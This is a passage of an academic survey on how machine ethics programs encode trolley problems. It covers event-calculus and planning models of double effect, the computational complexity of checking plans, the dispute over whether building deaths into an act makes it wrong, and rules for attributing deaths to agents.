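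In the simulations, two people stand at positions 4 and 5 on the first track. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two instead of five because the number does not matter as long as it is greater than one. In the switch case, the trolley can move from position 3 on the first track to position 0 on the second, and a third person stands at position 3 on the second track. In the footbridge case, the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of the first track, which stops the trolley and kills him.

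The logic is a *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ordinary logic programs, including the one by Berreby and colleagues, cannot represent these states reliably. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. In ordinary first-order logic, a program may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. That conclusion is false if the agent doesn't know who owns the knife.

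This matters for double effect because the doctrine refers to the agent's intentions. In the simulations, the modeller states that the agent ought to save the two people on the first track. A rule in the calculus turns an obligation into an intention when the agent believes it has that obligation, so the program derives an intention to save the two. It derives no intention that the third person die. The modeller has specified the agent's goal but has not labelled the killing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the program to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they defend the shortcut by pointing out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the people on the track.

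The program then checks the four conditions of double effect, with three changes. It requires that the action not be forbidden, rather than that it not be bad in itself. The agent must intend at least one good effect, in addition to intending no bad ones, and the action's net value must be above a threshold.

Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The formula for net value adds the values of the fluents that the action initiates and subtracts the values of those it terminates. On a narrow reading, switching could never pass, because the only fluent with nonzero value that it initiates is a death, and it cannot terminate the deaths of two people who have not died. The condition makes sense only if deaths that the action averts count as deaths it terminates. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate each case with and without the action, and comparing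 the two runs would identify the averted deaths. With two deaths averted and one caused, switching is worth +1 at each time point after all the collisions. The moral conditions thus treat the deaths as effects of the action, even though the trolley's motion comes between the action and the deaths in the world model.

To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect is a means to it. In the switch case, deleting the third person makes no difference, because the trolley still leaves the first track and the two survive. In the footbridge case, the deletion leaves the trolley with nothing to hit, so it kills the two. The printed formula mistakenly keeps the statements about the third person and deletes the rest, but the accompanying explanation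 makes the intention clear.

Deleting the man removes both his death and his body, which avoids the difficulty that the footbridge case poses for Pereira and Saptawijaya's later counterfactual test. This yields the common verdict but gives up the distinction between the two, so any harm to the man, even a torn coat, would count as a means to saving the others.

The test also fails when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. If a medicine cures a patient but makes her nauseous, and the model records the cure as a fluent that becomes true, deleting the patient also deletes the cure. The program would therefore classify her nausea as a means to the cure and forbid the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord recognize the underlying problem in their own example of a bat breaking a window. If the first event is the bat hitting the window, the test removes both the bat and the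 window. They call the definition "far from perfect" but sufficient as a first attempt.

The program permitted the switch and forbade the push. The two cases differed only in the condition on means, which held for the switch and failed for the push. The models contain 39 and 38 formulas, and no reported step took much more than a second. These runs show that a general theorem prover can handle the doctrine at this scale, but two cases are a small test of the doctrine itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took them from a psychological study with 19 trolley problems, four of which it describes in detail. They left out the third of those four, in which most people permit an action that double effect forbids because it uses harm as a means.

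If their claim to have produced the first computational simulations refers to double effect, it conflicts with their own review of earlier work, which lists implementations by Berreby and colleagues and by Pereira and Saptawijaya. The claim may instead refer to the doctrine of triple effect, a variant by the philosopher Frances Kamm that permits some harmful means as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

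Later versions changed the moral conditions but kept the underlying calculus. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe a version with an exception for self-sacrifice, which lets an agent use a bad effect as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself. This exception would remove the objection to the self-sacrificing drone in the model by Bonnemains and colleagues.

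Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose using double effect as a separate check on systems that other people have built. The check would need access to the system's intentions and prohibitions, because its behaviour and values are not enough. They imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car's action satisfies double effect. The check could not verify a black-box system, because it would have to rely on the system's own report of its intentions. A planning program is easier to check because its designers give it an explicit goal.

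## Encodings that move the trolley: automated planning

A planner is a program that takes a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Most formal principles in machine ethics judge one action at a time, which is a problem for plans with many actions. A utilitarian program that judged each step alone would reject any action that temporarily made things worse, even if a much better result depended on it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore define six principles for judging whole plans and apply them to the trolley problem. Lindner and Nebel had earlier helped build HERA, whose equations make the deaths depend directly on the lever. In the planning model, the deaths depend on the lever indirectly, through a tram.

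### The switch case as a planning task

A planning task consists of variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. Each variable has a fixed list of possible values, and a state gives every variable exactly one of them. For the switch case, Lindner and colleagues write the following task:

- **Variables.** The man on the side track is alive or dead, and so are the five men, whom a single variable represents as a group. The lever points left or right. The tram is at the start, on the left track or on the right track.
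- **Initial state.** Everyone is alive, the tram is at the start, and the lever points right, towards the five.
- **Goal.** The five are alive.
- **Pull** (action). Effect: the lever points the other way.
- **Advance** (exogenous event, at times 1 and 2). If the tram is at the start, it moves onto the track to which the lever points. If it is already on the left track, the man dies. If it is already on the right track, the five die.

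The effects of "advance" are *conditional*: they depend on the state in which the event occurs. This lets one event serve first as the tram's movement and then as the collision. The event also has a timetable, unlike the exogenous events in Sarmiento and colleagues' action language, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. At each step the agent acts first, and the tram advances afterwards:

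| Time | The agent pulls at time 0 | The agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tram at the start, lever right | tram at the start, lever right |
| 1 | lever left, tram on the left track | lever right, tram on the right track |
| 2 | the man is dead | the five are dead |

The tram's position is a single variable with a single value, so the tram cannot be on both tracks at once, which did happen to the trolley in the 2015 event calculus model. The modeller also does not have to rank the agent's action against the tram's movement, because the order within each step determines which comes first. The model also distinguishes a timely pull from a late one. If the bystander waits until time 1, the lever moves, but the tram is already on the right track and the five still die.

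The model does not represent where people stand. The event "advance" kills the man whenever the tram is on the left track, so a modeller who wanted an empty side track would have to rewrite the event. The death is no longer an effect of the agent's action, but the modeller still specifies it directly as an effect of "advance".

### Verdicts on pulling and on doing nothing

To apply moral principles, the modeller gives each fact a number. The man is worth +1 alive and −1 dead, the five are worth +5 alive and −5 dead, and the positions of the lever and the tram are worth 0. The value of a plan is the sum over its final state:

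- Pull: 5 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 4
- Do nothing: −5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = −4

The table gives the verdicts on pulling at time 0 and on the *empty plan*, in which the agent does nothing. The three verdicts marked with an asterisk were calculated from the definitions; Lindner and colleagues state the others.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull | Empty plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions has a negative value | permissible | permissible* |
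| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher total than its final state | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any harm in its final state | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have avoided any harm in its final state | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no harm in its final state is a means to the goal | permissible | permissible* |
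| Double effect | it passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final total is above zero | permissible | impermissible* |

The empty plan passes the deontological test because it contains no bad action. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues (2018) state that they regard inaction as neutral. The plan also passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test because the agent's goal, saving the five, is not achieved, so no harm can have been a means to it. Under double effect, the plan fails only on the total, which is −4.

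Bonnemains and colleagues use a direct encoding with no moving trolley, but the two papers reach the same verdict on each option under the three kinds of principle they share: consequentialist, deontological and double effect. Under those principles, having the moving trolley cause the deaths does not change the verdicts in the switch case.

The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Like Limarga and colleagues' principle of No New Harm, it leaves the bystander without a permissible option. Unlike No New Harm, it requires the agent to remove a harm that exists from the start if any plan can do so.

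Lindner and colleagues evaluate the empty plan, although it doesn't meet their own definition of a plan. They define a plan as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and in this task only pulling at time 0 saves the five. They have to use the word more loosely to get their verdicts, because if only sequences that saved the five counted as alternatives, every alternative would include the man's death, and both the do-no-harm and the Asimovian principles would permit pulling.

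The verdict under double effect also depends on giving survival a positive value. If the modeller assigned −1 to each death and 0 to each survival, the utilitarian would still pull, since −1 is better than −5. But double effect would forbid pulling, because the total would be negative and the goal would contain nothing of positive value.

Adding people who are in no danger can cause the opposite error. If the tram is heading for one person and pulling the lever would send it towards five, pulling gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4, and double effect forbids it. If the modeller adds ten people who are safe at home, worth +10, the total rises to 6. The program then permits killing five to save one, since pulling is neutral and the deaths are not a means. The condition should measure the difference that the plan makes, but it adds up everything in the final state. Comparing the total with the 14 for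 the empty plan, in which the agent does nothing, would catch the error.

### A value for the act and a value for the outcome

Lindner and colleagues assign values to actions independently of the values of facts. Pulling the lever is worth 0. In their footbridge model, pushing the man is worth −1, and his death on the track is worth another −1. An action may count as neutral, or even good, when all its effects are bad.

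Their reason is that, under deontology, an action is good or bad in itself, whatever its actual effects. If the program calculated an action's value from its effects, the deontological principle would become a principle about consequences. They leave it to the modeller to make the values of an action and its effects agree where that seems right, and add that a modeller may sometimes not want them to agree.

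As in Dennis and Fisher's model, an action with a death among its effects need not count as bad in itself, contrary to Sarmiento and colleagues' claim. Conversely, a modeller could keep the moving tram and change only the value of pulling, to −1. The deontological and double effect principles would then forbid pulling, while the other four verdicts would stay the same.

Because of this separation, the program contains no explanation of why pushing is worse than pulling. Someone entered −1 for pushing and 0 for pulling by hand. Berreby and colleagues' complaint about the labels in the 2007 logic programs applies here too, though less forcefully, because the program computes whether a death is a means. Pushing fails on that ground as well, so the verdict under double effect does not depend on the entered number alone.

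People seem to fill in such values without help. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) showed participants a robot's verdict on the switch case and a reason for it, then asked them to predict its verdict on the footbridge case. The analysis covered 245 people. Some had read that the man may pull the lever because "pulling a lever is not inherently bad", and others that he may do so because five saved lives are better than one. The first group thought it much less likely that the robot would permit the push. Nobody had told them how the robot valued pushing, so they must have supplied the judgment that pushing someone off a bridge is bad in itself. A planner has no such judgment built in, so its modeller has to specify one.

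### The cost of checking a plan

A program can check every principle in the switch case almost instantly. The model has 24 possible states, most of which never occur. A robot's task may have far more states. Lindner and colleagues prove how the difficulty of checking a given plan grows with the size of the task. These results concern the worst case and hold for any ordinary computer, however fast.

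The deontological principle requires the least computation. The program goes through the plan once and looks up the value of each action, so twice as many actions take about twice as long. It therefore runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Stenseke explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) that most theorists treat a problem as tractable exactly when a program can solve it in polynomial time.

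Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect are *co-NP-complete*. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If a plan violates do-no-harm, the proof is a list of actions to skip. The program runs the plan without them and confirms that the harm is gone. A "yes" answer is harder to establish, because the program has to rule out every such list. It has to test combinations of actions as well as single ones, because two actions may each be sufficient for a harm, which then disappears only if the agent skips both. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion combinations of actions to skip. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

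To prove that do-no-harm is this hard, Lindner and colleagues start from a well-known logic puzzle, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. They turn the formula into a plan in which running or skipping certain actions corresponds to making the variables true or false, and a harm is avoidable only if some choice satisfies the formula. Any program that can check the plan can therefore solve the puzzle. The printed proof mistakenly has the action that should remove the harm produce it, but the argument works once that is corrected. For double effect, the program can check most of the conditions quickly, but the search for harms that serve as means makes the principle hard to check.

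Checking whether a plan satisfies the utilitarian or Asimovian principle is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes every co-NP problem, and most theorists believe it also includes harder ones. To check either principle, the program must consider everything else the agent could have done, as well as the given plan.

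The proof for utilitarianism shows that checking whether a plan is permissible is at least as hard as planning itself. It adds two actions to an arbitrary planning task. An easy action gains 1 point, and a bonus action, available only after the agent has reached the original goal, gains 1 more. The plan consisting of the easy action alone is permissible only if the agent cannot get the second point, which means that no plan reaches the original goal. A program that could check such plans quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether a given planning task has a solution.

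In larger tasks, utilitarianism is among the principles that require the most computation, though it looks like the simplest in the trolley stories, where there are only two outcomes to compare. Double effect has a longer list of conditions, but the program only has to consider variations on the given plan.

Making deaths direct effects of actions would not by itself remove this computational difficulty. The proofs for utilitarianism and do-no-harm use no exogenous events, such as the movement of a tram. The difficulty comes from the number of ways an agent can combine actions.

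Stenseke reaches a similar result for an agent who must find the best combination of actions when the value of a combination is not the sum of the values of its actions. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters, and the number soon becomes unmanageable as actions are added. From this and many other results, including some on uncertainty and learning, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The planning results alone support a weaker claim, that no program can check every plan both exactly and quickly unless the standard conjectures about complexity are false. Many plans may still be easy to check, and Stenseke grants that small problems need not cause trouble in practice.

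### Planners after 2019

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel published a journal version, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (2020). Others tried to produce permissible plans instead of checking finished ones. Benninger's *Moral Planning* (2018), a master's project at Freiburg that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, had already compared several ways of generating plans that satisfy do-no-harm.

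Krarup and colleagues also generate plans, for which they return to a direct encoding of the switch case. Their model has no tram, and in the initial state the five are going to die. Pulling the lever makes that false and makes it true that the one will die, while refraining changes neither fact. The values are the same as in 2019, so the totals are again 4 and −4, and the verdicts under the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm principles are also the same.

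The agreement on do-no-harm depends on a change in the definition of causing. For Krarup and colleagues, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and is among the effects of one of the plan's actions. The program can check this in a single pass, without trying out combinations of skipped actions. The definition counts the death as caused by the plan because the model makes the death an effect of pulling. In the 2019 model, the plan's only action moves a lever and the tram kills the man, so under the same definition the plan would cause no death and do-no-harm would permit pulling. A modeller who wants to use the single-pass test therefore has to attach every relevant harm to an action in advance.

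Lindner and colleagues look only at the final state, so an agent may hurt someone as long as the injury heals before the end, unless the modeller adds a permanent record of it. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) instead expresses values in a temporal logic, so a value can apply to the whole course of events, such as a requirement that nobody is ever hurt. It ranks the values by priority and compares plans one rank at a time. A *moral conflict* exists when no plan satisfies all the values, and deciding whether one exists is also PSPACE-complete.

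The switch case is a moral conflict in this sense if the agent values the survival of everyone on both tracks. Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans within a rank. Under the first, a plan is better only if it satisfies everything the other plan satisfies and something more, so neither pulling nor doing nothing is better. The second counts satisfied values, so the result depends on how the modeller has written them. Pulling wins by five to one if there is one value for each person, but the two options tie if there is one value for each track. Their language has no exogenous events, so to include a moving tram, the modeller would have to list its movements among the effects of every action, including doing nothing.

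*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) goes beyond the trolley stories to cover actions with uncertain outcomes and several moral considerations at once. Its algorithm first looks for policies that are *undominated*, meaning that no alternative is better on one consideration and at least as good on all the others. It explores only promising parts of the problem, which avoids repeated sweeps through every state. Another 2025 design keeps the ethics out of the planner and connects the planner to external legal and ethical checkers. It is cited in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a paper on decisions under conflicting obligations, and its designers include Bourgne and Ganascia, who worked on the 2015 event calculus model.

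*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to help write the moral rules. An expert supplies the planning task and broad principles such as beneficence and privacy, and the model drafts rules that fit the situation. The user reviews and ranks the rules before the planner runs. The expert still has to describe what each action does, and so chooses whether a death is an effect of pulling the lever or of the tram moving.

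## Whether a built-in death makes pulling the lever wrong in itself

According to Sarmiento and colleagues, the choice between a direct and a dynamic encoding can change the moral verdict, because a program classifies pulling the lever as wrong in itself if a death is listed among the action's effects.

### The objection and its remedy

Sarmiento and colleagues trace the problem to programs that cannot follow a chain of causes. Such a program can link an act to a death in only two ways. Either the modeller lists the death among the act's effects, or the program compares the first state with the last and attributes every change to the agent. Comparing states can charge the agent with deaths that someone else caused, but they grant that it does not make the act look bad in itself. Their argument about wrongness concerns only the listed death, and it has five steps:

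1. In a direct encoding, one death is an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever, and five deaths are an intrinsic effect of doing nothing.
2. An act is intrinsically bad in relation to the right to life if somebody's death is among its intrinsic effects.
3. Both options are therefore intrinsically bad in relation to the right to life.
4. The model has then, in a way, equated pulling a lever with shooting someone.
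5. Pulling a lever is not like shooting someone, so the verdict is a product of the encoding.

The objection matters most for programs that apply double effect, because the first condition of that doctrine forbids any act that is bad in itself, however many lives it saves. If both options are bad in themselves, the program permits neither. A program that only counts the dead in the final state has no such condition, so the objection does not affect it.

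Sarmiento and colleagues make only the cautious general claim that these shortcuts *may* distort the assessment. But they state the second step without qualification and give no argument for it. They don't argue for the fifth step either, because they expect any reader to accept it.

To fix this, they give the two actions an intrinsic effect on the trolley's movement and none on anyone's life. Taken literally, this would mean that doing nothing also affects the trolley, which in fact carries on as before. The dynamic encoding of the switch case avoids this problem because pulling changes only the lever's position and doing nothing changes nothing. They accept that the program then needs a test for causation.

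### The 2015 rules applied to both encodings

The second step is the crucial one, and at least one program contains a rule that works this way. Berreby and colleagues wrote it for their 2015 event calculus model, and two of them, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, also worked on the 2022 paper. They hold that an event has moral significance only through its effects on the world. A collision, for example, matters only because it changes the condition of those involved. Four rules put this into practice, where E is any event, A is an action and R is a right, such as being alive:

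- `Undesirable(E) <- Effect(E, neg(R))`. An event is undesirable if it ends a right.
- `Desirable(E) <- Effect(E, R)`. An event is desirable if a right is among its effects.
- `Indifferent(E) <- not Desirable(E), not Undesirable(E)`. An event is indifferent if it is neither.
- `Impermissible(A) <- not Desirable(A), not Indifferent(A)`. An action is impermissible if it is neither desirable nor indifferent.

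The fourth rule expresses the first condition of double effect, which Berreby and colleagues call the nature-of-the-act condition. Neither they nor Sarmiento and colleagues report testing this rule on the two encodings. The derivations below are original to this report and were done by hand from the printed rules.

The program needs two changes before the test. The 2015 model requires the agent to either push or switch, so the test replaces these options with pulling the lever and doing nothing. The second change corrects an error in the fourth rule, which concludes `Impermissible(A)`. The constraint that discards forbidden actions checks for `Impermissible(A, T)`, which includes a time, so the rule as printed could never stop an action. The test assumes that the rule's conclusion also includes the time.

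In the direct encoding, the only effect of pulling the lever is that the one person is not alive. This effect ends a right, so pulling is undesirable. Since it has no other effect, pulling is neither desirable nor indifferent, and the fourth rule forbids it. The rule also forbids doing nothing, because the only effect is that the five are not alive. The agent must choose one of the two, so the solver finds no acceptable scenario and the program gives no answer. The objection is therefore correct under these rules.

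In the dynamic encoding, pulling changes only the position of the lever. No right depends on that position, so pulling is indifferent and satisfies the rule. It also meets the other conditions, because the collision with the one person does not prevent the collision with the five, and one death is fewer than five. Doing nothing passes too. It has no effects in the model, so the program classifies it as indifferent and traces no deaths back to it. The program therefore permits both options, and it would need a further principle, such as act utilitarianism, to recommend pulling.

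Suppose the modeller returns to the direct encoding and adds a second effect of pulling the lever, that the five stay alive. Being alive is a right, so pulling becomes desirable. It is also still undesirable, because the one person dies, but the fourth rule forbids only actions that are *not* desirable, so it no longer forbids pulling. The agent does the same thing and the same person dies, but the modeller has written down a fact that was already true at the start.

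This addition is plausible. Bonnemains and colleagues, whose model is also a direct encoding, define the effect of an event as a complete state of the world, including facts the event leaves unchanged. A faithful translation of their model into the 2015 language would therefore list the survival of the five, and the pull would not be wrong under the fourth rule. Under the same rule, shooting one person in a crowd would not be wrong either, provided the modeller recorded that the others were still alive.

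The program as a whole would still forbid the pull, but for a bad reason. One of its rules on means forbids an action if it has an undesirable consequence that has a desirable consequence. Berreby and colleagues count every event as a consequence of itself, to keep other rules short. The pull is now both undesirable and desirable, so the program treats it as both a bad means and the good end that the means brings about. Requiring the two consequences to be different events would remove this error.

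The table gives the results when the modeller lists the survivors for both options, so doing nothing also has the effect that the one person stays alive.

| Encoding | Options forbidden by the nature-of-the-act rule | Options permitted by the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, deaths only | both | neither |
| Direct, deaths and survivors | neither | neither |
| Direct, deaths and survivors, with the rule on means corrected | neither | both |
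| Dynamic | neither | both |

The third row is not a success for the direct encoding. The program permits both options partly because it assigns weights only to crashes. This encoding contains no crash, so the program never compares one death with five.

In their 2017 framework, Berreby and colleagues changed the rule so that an action is bad in itself if it involves people and any of its effects negates a right, even if it also has good effects. Listing the survivors would therefore no longer stop pulling the lever from being bad in itself. But the rule applies only if the modeller records that the action involves people. In the paper's medical example, the separate events of curing and killing are recorded as involving people, but giving the treatment is not. As a result, none of the three treatments is bad in itself, although each leads to at least 20 deaths. The framework was already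 consistent with the advice that Sarmiento and colleagues gave five years later.

### The remedy applied to a gunshot

Sarmiento and colleagues object that the direct encoding treats a lever like a gun. The dynamic encoding also treats them alike if the modeller describes the gun in equal detail. Suppose that pulling the trigger only sets a bullet in motion, one exogenous event carries the bullet to the victim, and another kills him. Under the 2015 rules, pulling the trigger is then as indifferent as pulling the lever. The direct encoding makes both acts bad in themselves. Switching to the dynamic encoding removes that unwanted verdict on the lever, but it also removes the verdict on the gun and does not explain how the two acts differ.

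If the shot saves nobody, the conditions on means and proportion do not apply. The 2017 framework's principle against purely bad actions would forbid the shot, but only because of its consequences, whereas many people would say that shooting at someone is wrong in itself.

A modeller who agrees has to state what makes it wrong without mentioning the death. For example, the model could include a right not to be shot at, which ends as soon as the agent fires, whether or not the bullet hits. The 2015 rule would then forbid the shot and still permit pulling the lever. Berreby and colleagues similarly say that stealing and lying are wrong by nature, but that the act of pushing alone is not. Their rules can express this only through rights, so a lie would be bad in itself only if the model contained a right that lying ends.

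### Programs that value the act separately

The fault arises only when a model both includes a death among the effects of an act and infers the badness of the act from its effects. Sarmiento and colleagues cite the model by Bonnemains and colleagues as an example of building in the death, but that model values decisions separately from their effects, as does the one by Lindner and colleagues. In Lindner and colleagues' footbridge model, the man's death is a direct effect of the push, with no collision in between, but the push counts as bad only because the modellers gave it a value of −1. With a value of 0, their deontological principle would permit it. The later planner by Krarup and colleagues permits pulling the lever for this reason.

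These models show that the second step of the argument does not hold in general. Sarmiento and colleagues could reply that a modeller who can enter 0 for pulling a lever can also enter 0 for shooting, and the program will accept it. Their own approach requires less of the modeller, because the program works out whether the act is bad from the facts and a list of rights.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They classify killing as bad but decline to explain how their function reaches such results, because the nature of a decision depends on context. For example, they note that people would probably judge denouncing a criminal differently from denouncing someone in 1945. Their function cannot represent that difference because its only input is the decision, not the state of the world. The modeller would have to treat the two denunciations as different decisions and assign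 each a value by hand.

Separate valuation has an advantage for a program that applies double effect. If every act with a death among its effects were bad in itself, the first condition would forbid all such acts under a direct encoding, and the conditions on means and proportion would never matter. A modeller can avoid this by keeping the direct encoding and valuing acts separately from their effects, or by keeping a rule that values acts by their effects and moving the deaths to later events. Sarmiento and colleagues recommend the second solution, but their argument does not rule out the first.

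### One act or two

An older question in the philosophy of action underlies the dispute. When the bystander pulls the lever and kills a man, has he performed one action or two?

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered a similar case in *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, fills a house's tank with contaminated water and poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that he performs one action, which has four descriptions. The American philosopher Donald Davidson took the same view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). His example is someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On this view, the bystander's pulling the lever and his killing the man are the same action.

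Calling an act a killing describes it by something that happens later, much as "the man who started the fire" describes a person by a fire. The death is still a separate event, so the description does not by itself support the direct encoding. In *Agency* (1971), Davidson concluded that all people ever do, strictly speaking, is move their bodies, and that what follows depends on the world. The dynamic encoding fits this view well because it places the pull at one time and the death three steps later. On a strict reading, even the new position of the lever is a consequence, and the model should begin with the movement of the bystander's hand.

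If moving the switch and killing the person are the same act, a program that records killing as bad and moving the switch as neutral seems to assign two values to that act. This is consistent only if an act can be bad under one description and neutral under another. Anscombe and Davidson thought that intention depends on description in this way. In Davidson's example, a person intentionally flips a light switch but unintentionally alerts a prowler by doing so. It is less clear that being bad in itself also depends on description. If it does not, the modeller's choice of words for the act should not affect its value.

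Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, argued in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that these are different acts. He held that an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and that pulling a lever is a different property from killing a man. The bystander kills the man *by* pulling the lever, but he does not pull the lever by killing the man, which would be puzzling if the two were the same act. It also seems right to say that the pull caused the death, but odd to say that the killing did.

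Timing is a further problem for the view that the pull and the killing are one act. In the dynamic encoding, the pull is over by the end of the first step and the man dies at the end of the third. If the pull is the killing, the bystander has finished killing the man while the man is still alive. Defenders answer that the pull was the killing all along, although nobody could correctly call it that until the man died. Similarly, a birth may be the birth of a future president decades before anyone can describe it that way.

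Goldman's view allows a model to contain both acts, each with its own value. Pulling would change the lever, and a further rule would state that the agent also kills someone if a causal chain leads from the pull to that person's death. The modeller would have to decide which of these acts the first condition of double effect applies to. The pull can pass if the condition applies only to the pull, but if it applies to every act the agent performs, and killing is bad, it forbids the pull even when the death comes from the trolley. On Goldman's view, therefore, moving the death to a later event does not guarantee the verdict that Sarmiento and colleagues want.

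One rule in the 2017 framework works like the stricter version. To model a code of conduct that prohibits killing, Berreby and colleagues forbid any action that has a killing among its consequences, however long the causal chain. The rule forbids all three treatments in their medical example. In the switch case, it would reverse the pattern in the objection. It would forbid pulling the lever in a dynamic encoding that records the collision as a killing, but would forbid nothing in a direct encoding that lists a death without a separate killing event.

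In *Action and Responsibility* (1965), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term *accordion effect* for the way a description of what someone did can stretch to include an effect or shrink to leave it out. If the bystander pulled a lever and this caused a man's death, people can usually say that the bystander killed the man, even if he did not intend the death. How far an *intention* stretches is a separate difficulty, called the closeness problem, which the footbridge case raises. A direct encoding is like the stretched description, which includes the deaths, and a dynamic encoding is like the shrunken one, which includes only pulling the lever.

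The accordion effect does not settle how many acts there are. Davidson accepted it and counted one act, while Goldman could say that each longer description refers to another act. The effect also does not make the longer description false. Berreby and colleagues cite Feinberg's *Doing and Deserving* (1970), the book in which he reprinted the essay, for the idea that agents are responsible for the states of affairs they cause. Their program keeps the description of the action short and links the action to the deaths through causal chains.

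On either view of acts, then, the bystander kills the man on the side track, so it is not a mistake for a direct encoding to connect the bystander with the death. The comparison with shooting adds the claim that this killing is wrong in itself. That claim needs a moral premise, such as the second step of the objection, and the premise would be just as open to dispute if the model traced the death through every movement of the trolley.

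## Which deaths are charged to the agent

In a dynamic encoding, the agent moves a lever and the trolley does the killing, so the program needs a rule for which deaths to count against the agent. Researchers in machine ethics have used at least four:

- **State comparison** attributes every change between the first state and the last to the agent.
- **The chain rule** follows effects and preconditions from the act to the death.
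- **The but-for test** asks whether the death would have happened without the act.
- **The NESS test** asks whether the act was a necessary member of some set of conditions that was enough for the death.

If the agent pulls the lever in the ordinary switch case, all four charge him with one death. They disagree when someone else is also acting, as in these two cases:

- **The hitman.** The agent pulls the lever at time 0. At time 1, as the trolley enters the side track, a hitman shoots the man there dead. At time 2, the trolley runs over the body.
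- **The two levers.** Two agents, A and B, each have a lever that sets the points to the side track. Both pull at time 0, and either pull would have been enough.

Lawyers and philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*, because more than one factor would have been enough to cause the outcome. In the hitman case, the shot *preempts* the trolley, which would otherwise have killed the man. In the other case, the pulls *duplicate* each other.

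Sarmiento and colleagues argue against state comparison with a version of the hitman case, and test the last two rules on a pair of polluting factories with the same structure as the two levers. The other results for the two cases are this report's own, derived by applying the published definitions by hand. The trolley in these cases hits anyone on its track, dead or alive, as in the 2015 event calculus model.

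### Comparing the first state with the last

In the hitman case, the man is alive at the start and dead at the end, so state comparison charges the agent with his death. Sarmiento and colleagues object that somebody else killed him. They add that such errors become unavoidable once other agents can act on the world at the same time. The agent would be charged even if it left the lever alone, since the hitman fires anyway. With two levers, the rule charges both agents, because it charges whichever one the program is assessing.

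State comparison needs no theory of causation. When a program only ranks options, the death wrongly charged to the agent doesn't affect the ranking, because it appears under every option. If the hitman fires whatever the agent does, pulling ends with one person dead and doing nothing ends with six. Pulling is then better by five deaths, compared with four without the hitman, which is correct because pulling no longer adds a death. An act utilitarian program can therefore use state comparison safely, but the method is unsafe for a program that applies double effect or forbids causing harm, because those principles depend on what the agent itself brought about.

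### Following effects and preconditions

The chain rule of Berreby and colleagues needs only one simulated course of events and, as the case of Suzy and Billy showed, gives the right answer even when there is a backup cause. It also works for the two levers. Each pull sets the points to the side track, and that setting leads to the collision, so the rule charges both agents.

The hitman case shows a gap in the 2015 model, which does not require people to be alive for the trolley to collide with them. The collision's listed effect is that they are not alive, and the rule requires only that this be true at the next time point, which it is, because the man was already dead. The rule therefore seems to make his death a consequence of the collision, and so of the pull, and to charge the agent as well as the hitman.

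This gap can change a verdict. The program forbids diverting the trolley from one person towards five. It would still forbid this if a hitman had already shot the five dead, because it counts the people in a group whether or not they are alive. The trolley would then kill the one living person instead of hitting five dead bodies.

A modeller could clear the agent by adding the condition that a collision requires living people, as in the dynamic encoding of the switch case. But in the 2015 model the collision also stops the trolley, so with this condition a dead body on the track would no longer stop it.

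The links in the chain carry no times, a second gap that does not show up in the trolley cases. Suppose Ann turns a lamp on and then off, and Ben later turns it on again and takes a photograph. Ann's act had the effect that the lamp was on, which was a precondition of the photograph, so the rule counts the photograph as a consequence of what she did. It would do so even if she had first turned the lamp on after Ben took the picture. Lindner and colleagues criticise the 2015 model for using "simple syntactical means" to identify causes, and these examples support that criticism.

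### Leaving the act out

The but-for test is common in law, and HERA applies it to structural equations. Its main advantage is that it measures the difference an agent makes, which is what someone deciding whether to act needs to know. It may also be close to how people think. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) cites strong experimental evidence that people understand causes through counterfactual reasoning.

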